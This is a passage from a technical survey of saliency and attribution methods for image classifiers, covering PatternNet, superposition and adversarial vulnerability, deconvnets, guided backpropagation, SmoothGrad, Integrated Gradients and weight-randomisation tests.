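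Independent noise in each pixel makes cancellation less effective, because a weighted sum cannot subtract the noise and large weights amplify it. If both pixels in the example have independent noise of variance 1, the best weights become about $(0.36, -0.29)$. With a noise variance of 10, they are about $(0.07, -0.02)$, which is much closer to the direction of $(1, 0)$. Kindermans and colleagues note that training with such noise has the same effect as the usual penalty on large weights. This fits Tanay and Griffin's observation that strongly regularised weights looked like digits.

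The pattern, however, can include pixels that the unit ignores. Suppose a third pixel also equals $s$, and the unit gives it a weight of zero. The pattern is now $(1, 0, 1)$, because the third pixel still rises and falls with the output. Similarly, a cow detector that makes no use of grass would have grass in its pattern if cows usually stand on grass. Because the pattern depends partly on the data, it can fail the criterion of use, while the weights meet that criterion but may fail recognition. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also compute an attribution by multiplying the weights and pattern pixel by pixel. Here the attribution is $(1, 0, 0)$, which leaves out both the haze pixel and the pixel that the unit ignores.

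### PatternNet

A unit in a deep network also computes a weighted sum, usually followed by a ReLU. PatternNet, a method by Kindermans and colleagues, estimates a pattern for every unit from training images, then runs the ordinary backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights.

The ReLU requires one change. It discards negative sums, so the weights need to cancel distractors only on inputs that open the gate. PatternNet therefore estimates one pattern from the inputs with a positive sum $y$ and another from the rest, and uses the first one in the backward pass. With $\mathbb{E}_+$ for the average over inputs where $y > 0$, it is

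$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\, \mathbb{E}[y]}{w \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\, \mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

The team tested the method on VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the unit's input and measured how well the best linear readout could predict the unit's output from the remainder. A complete estimate would leave nothing in the remainder that helped the readout predict the output. They fitted the patterns on one half of the training images and the readouts on the other half, then computed the scores on 50,000 further images.

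Random directions removed almost none of the information. The weights removed some in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The patterns removed far more in every layer. This is unsurprising, because estimating them minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because it means that a unit in the middle of VGG-16 typically responds to something that looks quite unlike its weights.

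A second test covered the whole network. The team divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their attribution, and replaced them one at a time with their mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when the two-part pattern was used to rank the patches. A simpler version, with a single pattern for positive and negative sums, did worse than the plain weights. It had scored about as well as the two-part version in nearly all the convolutional layers, so good estimates for single units do not necessarily produce a good explanation of the network.

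PatternNet's pictures are also crisper than gradients and come close to the original photograph. Part of this may be unrelated to what the network learned. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so multiplying any weight vector, even a random one, by $\text{Cov}(x)$ strengthens its smooth parts and suppresses speckle.

### A part of the logit that no answer depends on

Cancellation makes a gradient hard to read, but the gradient still reflects the network's answers. Part of a logit's gradient may not reflect them at all. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The softmax then gives

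$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

so every probability stays the same for every image. But each logit's gradient changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. If $g(x) = v \cdot x$ and $v$ is a picture of a teapot, a strong enough $g$ makes every logit gradient look like a teapot, in a network that may never have seen one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this argument to show that logit gradients can be arbitrary without any change in how the network classifies.

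They then asked why logit gradients in ordinary networks have any visible structure. They proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like, with a density proportional to $e^{z_c(x)}$, and that the gradients look structured when this density roughly matches the real one. To test this, they added a training term based on score matching, which pulls a model's gradients towards those of the data's log-density. A closer match made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and a worse match had the opposite effect. The extra term may also change how the network classifies, so the experiments do not isolate the shared function $g$. Still, the results make it plausible that a gradient can look meaningful for reasons other than the evidence that separates the classes.

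In practice, the size of the shared part depends on training. In the last layer, $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the activity of the layer below. Gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss changes each $w_c$ by a multiple of $(p_c - y_c)\,h$, with $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the $p_c$ and the $y_c$ sum to one, so the changes to the $w_c$ sum to zero, and the average of the $w_c$ keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. The average of 1,000 independent random vectors is only about 3% as long as a typical one. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, break the exact cancellation. Even so, most trained classifiers probably have no shared pattern like the teapot unless someone adds one.

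The problem disappears if the gradient comes from a quantity that the probabilities determine. The added $\nabla g$ cancels in the difference between two logit gradients, $\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b$. It also cancels in the gradient of the log-probability, which is the class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The problem affects the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which use the gradient of the raw logit, but not the perturbations of the fast gradient sign method, which use the gradient of the log-probability.

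Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score to keep other classes out of their class images. The remedy brings another class back in, so the gradient of "ostrich" minus "crane" may mostly show what would make the image less like a crane. The network's answers determine only how classes compare, even though a raw logit seems to describe one class by itself.

### More features than dimensions

A third reason is superposition, which the previous section introduced. Under superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

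Take three features in a plane, with unit-length directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to each other. If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the layer's activity is $h = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + f_3 v_3$. The network reads feature 2 back with the product $v_2 \cdot h$. Any two of the directions have a dot product of $-0.5$, so the readout is

$$r_2 = f_2 - 0.5 f_1 - 0.5 f_3$$

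When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the network recovers the features without error. Superposition works as long as features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. But an attacker can move the activity one unit against $v_1$, which raises the readouts of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each. Natural images don't do this, because a feature never has a negative strength.

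The gradient of $r_2$ with respect to the three features is $(-0.5, 1, -0.5)$. Drawn as a picture, it would show feature 2 mixed with faint negatives of features 1 and 3, whose only connection to feature 2 is that they share its plane. A change of length 1 along this mixture raises the readout by 1.22, compared with 1 for changing $f_2$ alone, so the mixture is also more effective for an attacker.

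Unlike cancellation, where the weight on the haze pixel removes an error, interference adds one, because the readout overlaps with features 1 and 3. The covariance correction therefore doesn't help with a linear readout. If the features vary independently and equally, the corrected pattern is $(-0.33, 0.67, -0.33)$, which points in the same direction as the gradient because the output also contains the other two features. PatternNet's version can isolate feature 2 if at most one feature is ever present, because $r_2$ is then positive only when $f_2$ is, and $a_+$ is $(0, 1, 0)$. The attack works equally well in either case because it depends on the weights.

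When there are many features, most of a readout's gradient can come from features other than the one it is meant to read. If $n$ unit-length directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the gradient of one readout has a squared length of $n/m$, of which the intended feature contributes 1. At ten features per dimension, the other features therefore make up 90% of the squared length. Each has its own pattern in the pixels, and a sum of many faint, unrelated patterns could well look like noise.

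Elhage and colleagues measured this in small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial features. They calculated the most damaging perturbation of a given length directly from the weights, because this worked better than searching with gradients. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as the ratio $n/m$ would suggest. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley add that a network learns during training to cope with interference from the feature combinations in its training data, but unusual combinations can still add up in the direction of a target feature.

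### Attacks that use the interference

The most detailed test is *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025). In its artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ numbers, and a linear decoder turns these into $k$ logits. When $m < k$, the classes have to overlap. The correct label depends only on simple sums, so the researchers could recompute it after each attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

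The perturbation that most increases logit $b$ over logit $a$, for a given length, is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the decoder's weights for the two classes. This is a pullback: it carries the difference between two output directions back to the input through the transpose of the encoder. Attacks found by repeated gradient steps matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula is simply the gradient of the logit difference in a linear network, and a gradient-based attack could hardly have found anything else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, also note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

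The controls are better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues made the middle layer as wide as the number of classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept the layer at two dimensions and raised the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attacks of one size fell from 100% to 56.3%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed above 99%. They also forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between two other classes then did not change the inputs for that class.

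Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the best perturbation also stays the same. The account therefore predicts that attacks should transfer between networks whose features have the same arrangement up to a rotation. That arrangement depends on which inputs occur together. When the inputs were uncorrelated, independently trained networks arranged the classes differently, and about 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations across all the classes gave every network nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

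For photographs, the October 2025 version started from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers froze this network and added a narrow linear layer before the ten class scores. In the table, "accuracy kept" is a network's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on clean images. The largest change allowed to any pixel value is $\epsilon$. Transfer is the rate at which attacks on one network fooled another trained from a different random seed.

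| Width of the added layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy kept, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Accuracy kept, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Transfer, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

As the theory predicts, the network was more vulnerable and attacks transferred better when the layer was narrower. But a layer of width 10 has room for ten perpendicular class directions, and attacks with $\epsilon = 0.05$ still cut that network's accuracy by about 90%. So most of the vulnerability was present even when the layer's width did not force the classes to overlap. It could come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure.

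In the 2026 version, Shi and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four image datasets. They found that the attacks matched the interference between classes more closely as the added layer got narrower, but that robustness stayed low and roughly constant. This suggests that interference between classes is more closely related to an attack's direction than to whether it succeeds.

The prediction about transfer has limits too. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs, whose accuracy after fine-tuning was close to 100%. The ten classes were now roughly equally far apart, and their order varied with the random seed. The networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had arranged the classes similarly because they confused the same pairs, such as cats and dogs. Without those shared confusions, nothing in the class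 layer would make attacks transfer, so any transfer between networks of this kind must have another source.

Superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, in perpendicular directions. Small perturbations built from these frequencies still made it fail, and none transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies. The researchers constructed an attack from the frequencies alone, without using gradients. Its length was 0.22, close to the 0.17 that a gradient search needed.

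### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, networks trained to resist attack should have less of it. Gorton and Lewis found this in their toy models. Their evidence from ResNet18 is less direct, because nobody knows a real network's features in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoder rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that how accurately it rebuilds the activity could differ between networks for other reasons.

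Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit in. He compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions, multiplying 30 of them by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features. A normally trained network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

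The result is clear, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, which is roughly 1 for Elimadi's sparsest data. That is about five times the maximum strength of a weak feature, so an attack can overwrite any weak feature completely. Ignoring weak features also adds little to the network's error, because the error depends on squared differences and a weak feature contributes about 900 times less to it than a strong one. Non-robust features in photographs are much more useful to a classifier than these weak features are to the network, and Elimadi describes his version as an approximation.

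Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They ran a sparse autoencoder on a layer, calculated each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activity, and turned the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four entries have equal shares, $F = 4$, and if one entry dominates, $F$ is close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. On simple tasks, networks with spare capacity became more robust under adversarial training while $F$ went up. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, $F$ went down. The pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18, and for datasets from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

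This contradicts the simple prediction that more robustness always means less superposition. It does not show that interference is harmless, because $F$ counts features without measuring how much their directions overlap. A network with spare capacity could represent more features and still keep the directions of those that matter to its answers nearly perpendicular. Shi and colleagues think controlled examples have established the link between shared directions and vulnerability, but that it is still unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

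## How activity is projected back to pixels

Researchers who build an artificial task know its features in advance, but with a network trained on photographs they have only the activity of its units and need a way to turn it back into a picture. This is easy in the first layer, where the filters act directly on pixels and researchers can display their weights as small images. To get pictures for the higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet. They and a colleague had proposed it in 2011 for learning without labels, but here they used it only to probe a network that was already trained.

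### The deconvnet, layer by layer

A projection starts with an ordinary forward pass on a chosen photograph. Zeiler and Fergus pick one activation, such as the strongest response in a feature map (the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image), and set all other activations in that layer to zero. The remaining value then travels down through the network, with up to three operations per layer:

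1. *Unpooling.* Max pooling loses the position of the response it keeps, so the forward pass records that position in a "switch". If a neighbourhood held (1, 4, 2, 0), the switch points to the second place, and a signal of 3 coming down becomes (0, 3, 0, 0).
2. *Rectification.* A feature map has no negative values after its ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed maps to have none either, so they put the downward signal through a ReLU of its own.
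3. *Filtering.* Each remaining value adds a copy of its filter, scaled by that value, to the layer beneath, and overlapping copies sum. This amounts to a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result is an estimate of the activity one layer down, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

Most of the deconvnet's projection is ordinary backpropagation. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures layer by layer and showed that the switches do the same thing as the gradient rule for max pooling, and that the deconvnet's flipped filters are the ones the chain rule gives for a convolution. Apart from a contrast normalisation step that Zeiler and Fergus leave out on the way back to pixels, the deconvnet differs from the gradient only at the ReLU.

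### Three rules for the ReLU

Let $u$ be a ReLU's input on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. Backpropagation passes $R$ on if $u$ is positive, and the deconvnet passes it on if $R$ is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both and called the result guided backpropagation:

$$R_{\text{gradient}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[u > 0], \qquad R_{\text{deconvnet}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0], \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[u > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

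Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $u$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above $R$ | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient passes | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 6 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the methods differ because the gradient rule uses the forward activity, which depends on the photograph, while the deconvnet uses the signal from the higher layers. Later descriptions sometimes confuse the methods. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) says that the deconvnet passes a signal only where the ReLU was on, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the published deconvnet.

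The choice of rule can determine whether the network responds to the resulting direction at all. The two-pixel network from the first section had a gradient of $(6, -3)$ for the image $(0.5, 0.2)$, because unit $b$'s gate was closed. The deconvnet does not use the gate. The signals 3 and 5 are both positive, so the projection is $3(2, -1) + 5(-1, 1) = (1, 2)$. A small step along $(1, 2)$ does not change the logit, because $6 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot 2 = 0$, so the direction fails even the sensitivity test. The numbers are contrived, but the deconvnet's rule does not prevent the same result in a large network.

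The deconvnet would also return $(1, 2)$ for every other image, because only the switches make a projection depend on the photograph, and this network has no pooling to supply them. Springenberg and colleagues had the same problem with a real network, in which they had replaced max pooling with convolutions that move two positions at a time. The deconvnet still drew clear patterns for the lowest three layers, but nothing sharp or recognisable for higher ones. They attributed this to units in higher layers responding to many different images, so that the pattern to draw depends on the photograph. Guided backpropagation worked well in the same network because the forward gates carry information about the photograph. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet in a network with max pooling.

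The haze example from the previous section suggests one reason why dropping negative signals makes pictures cleaner. Suppose a network gives each pixel its own unit and computes $z = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$, which equals the signal $s$. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, which includes the haze pixel. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal sent back to the second unit and returns $(1, 0)$, the pattern of $s$. But if a single unit does the subtraction, $z = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, guided backpropagation returns $(1, -1)$. When $s$ and the haze are positive, both networks have the same output and gradient, so the pictures differ only because the networks divide the computation among their units differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect in an explanation. They require methods to treat networks with identical outputs identically, a property they call implementation invariance.

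Cleaner pictures may also contain less information about the class. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. Of the methods they compared, guided backpropagation seemed to separate the classes least. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, describe pixel-level maps of this kind as rich in detail but not specific to a class. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps largely do not depend on the learned weights.

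### From corners to dog faces

For each feature map they displayed, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs, projected each separately, and printed the projections beside the corresponding image patches. In layer 2, the projections showed corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 showed textures such as mesh and printed text, layer 4 showed dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses.

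The projections sometimes suggested what a map responded to when the photographs alone did not. One map in layer 5 responded to nine patches that seemed to have little in common. Its projections showed mainly the grass in the background, so the map apparently detected grass.

Zeiler and Fergus note that because the switches come from one particular photograph, the projection resembles a small piece of that photograph, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. They add that the projections are not samples from the model, since no process generates an image. If a projection shows a sharp dog face, some of that sharpness therefore comes from the dog in the photograph, and people's ability to recognise the face is weak evidence that the unit represents a face in the same detail.

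Zeiler and Fergus mention in a footnote that they also tried using the forward gates instead of the ReLU on the way down to pixels. That would have given the gradient, apart from the missing normalisation. They rejected it because the pictures were significantly less clear. This may have been sensible for a visualisation tool, but they chose the backward rule partly because it produced recognisable pictures, so the pictures being recognisable is weaker evidence of what the network responds to.

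### What the grey square tests

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections against the network's behaviour by moving a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity in the layer 5 map that had responded most strongly to the intact photograph. They show results for three photographs.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the projection of the strongest map showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, which showed an Afghan hound among other objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the class probability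 depended on the dog.

In each case the map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus conclude from this that the visualisation "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that the test validates their other projections too.

The grey-square test supports this for the region. Differences in score between the square's positions are informative because the square is about equally unusual in a photograph wherever it is. This addresses Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to tests that alter pixels, which is that a score may drop simply because the network was not trained on such images.

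The test does not show that the drawn pattern is accurate, because the square removes everything in the region at once, including outline, fur and colour. A blurred blob over the dog's face would have passed as well as a detailed drawing of its eyes and nose. Testing the pattern would require changing what is in the region without covering it, or showing the network the projection itself and measuring whether the unit responds. The last two photographs also show that a map can respond strongly without being what the answer mostly depends on, so even a perfect picture of the strongest feature would not show that the network uses that feature to reach its answer.

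Zeiler and Fergus's longer account describes another experiment, which bears on content without relying on projections. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether each unit's activity changed in the same direction across the dogs. In layer 5, the average disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. So layer 5 seems to respond somewhat similarly to an eye in different dogs, though five photographs are very few. By layer 7, the difference between facial and random parts had almost disappeared.

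### A picture that led to a better network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find and fix problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters showed very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and projections from the second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling fine detail too coarsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that its filters moved four pixels at a time. When they reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2, the artefacts disappeared.

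The redesigned network was also more accurate. The share of validation images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% in the paper's replication of AlexNet to 16.5%. The error for the single best guess fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The new network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the gain isn't due to the first layer alone.

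This is good evidence that the pictures are useful for diagnosis, but only modest evidence that they depict features. Some of the aliasing may have come from the projection itself, because copies of an 11-pixel filter placed four pixels apart overlap unevenly. In that case, a projection could reveal a coarse stride but still show poorly what any one unit detects.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

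The exact gradient usually gives a much less attractive picture. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps show roughly where the object is, but a map might cover only the object's most distinctive part. To get bounding boxes, the researchers therefore treated the top 5% of pixels in a map as foreground and the bottom 30% as background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to classify the rest. They also averaged each map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

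*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations for the noise from earlier work. The scattered pixels may be important to the network's decision, the gradient may fluctuate meaninglessly from one image to the next, or the score may have levelled off so that important pixels have small gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues illustrated the fluctuation by adding faint random noise to a photograph and following the gradient at a single pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look the same to people, and the network classified every image between them correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives changed substantially, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient, probably because gates flip along the line.

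Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how fast this gets worse with depth. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, in which each path contributes the product of its weights if every gate along it is open. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two images agree only through paths that are open for both. If each image opens half the gates in every layer, independently of the other, a path that is open for one image has a chance of one half per layer of being open for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation is

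$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Two nearly identical images share far more gates than this. By the same reasoning, if a fraction $q$ of the open gates in each layer stays open, the correlation is $q^L$, and even 95% over 16 layers gives only 0.44. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay considerably. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer), the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

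These results concern untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also describe how the gradient varies between images, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is variation between pixels of one image. Convolution could connect the two kinds of variation. If a network's score doesn't change when the whole photograph moves by one pixel, its gradient map moves by one pixel too. The gradient at a neighbouring pixel is then what the original pixel's gradient would have been in a shifted photograph. If the gradient changes abruptly between such similar photographs, a single map would therefore look uneven, at least in a network without strides.

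Strides also add a regular pattern to the gradient. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2-by-2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over an image two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, where a one-pixel filter with a stride of 2 uses a quarter of its input positions and passes no gradient to the rest. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) followed the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and found that fine-grained variation increased towards the pixels. Max pooling contributed a checkerboard pattern, which was weaker in a version of the network with average pooling.

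These grids come from the architecture, so an untrained network would have them too, and we can learn little from them about what the network learned in training. But they are not errors in the gradient, because the score does respond more to some pixels than to their neighbours, and an attacker can exploit that.

### Averaging over nearby images

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into those that change the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does, and those that average over added noise. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, is of the averaging kind. It leaves the backward pass alone and averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

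$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla z_c(x + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. After looking through 200 random photographs, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients. They evaluated the maps only by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. A map could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the few largest values before displaying it.

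The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad estimates the exact input gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output is the mean logit over noisy copies of the photograph. A small step along this gradient raises the mean logit, but not necessarily the logit of the photograph itself. A $\sigma$ of 10% is about 25 brightness levels, whereas a change of one level can be enough for an adversarial perturbation, so SmoothGrad can average away variation on the scale at which attacks work. Whether this removes noise or evidence depends on what the map is meant to explain. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the scattered pixels may faithfully describe the network.

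The noise SmoothGrad adds can push pixel values out of range. A white pixel is already at its maximum, so about half of the noisy copies make it brighter than any real image could be. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range values, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6%.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses scores that have levelled off. Their example is a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays there. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, which would suggest that the input doesn't matter, although it produced the whole output. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the image $x$:

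$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the values for all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The same identity, without the split into pixels, gives the exact loss at the end of an attack's path. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

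The averaging makes a difference only if the gradient changes along the line. In the two-pixel network, darkening the image $(0.5, 0.2)$ evenly to black flips no gate, so Integrated Gradients gives the gradient multiplied by the image, $(0.5 \cdot 6,\ 0.2 \cdot (-3)) = (3, -0.6)$. These values sum to the logit, 2.4. Integrated Gradients also gives the gradient multiplied by the image for the logits of any ReLU network whose units have no constant terms, if black has the value zero.

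Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients by axioms rather than by the pictures it produces. They show that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and give different answers. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, while an average over the two orders in which the inputs could change assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

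The factor $x_i - x'_i$ also adds content from the photograph itself to the map. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying a map by the image can produce an edge where the underlying map has none, and that a black ball on a white background will never appear if black is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline $x'$ to have a score near zero, but a tiny perturbation can give a photograph of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation could contain traces of the perturbation.

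## Testing whether the maps depend on what the network learned

Smilkov and colleagues could judge their maps only by eye, but the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues doesn't require knowing what a correct map looks like.

### Randomising weights and labels

They ran one test on the weights and another on the labels. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the class scores down to the pixels, and recomputed the map at each step. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest trained. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show how images relate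 to labels.

The team compared maps in several ways. They computed Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially under both kinds of randomisation. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map by adding up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed the test, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Even in a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation gave positive values to most of a digit.

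In the maps from Integrated Gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the image, a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomised. The rank correlation stayed high if signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A four-pixel image $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ shows how this can happen. If the gradient is $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ before randomisation and $(-1, 4, -2, 1)$ afterwards, multiplying by the image gives $(0, 0, 3, -2)$ and $(0, 0, -2, 1)$. The rank correlation between these is 1 without signs and −1 with them. Black pixels stay at zero whatever the gradient is, so the outline of the bright ones survives.

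The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. Its maps changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation when measured by SSIM on ImageNet, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

### How a backward ReLU recovers the photograph

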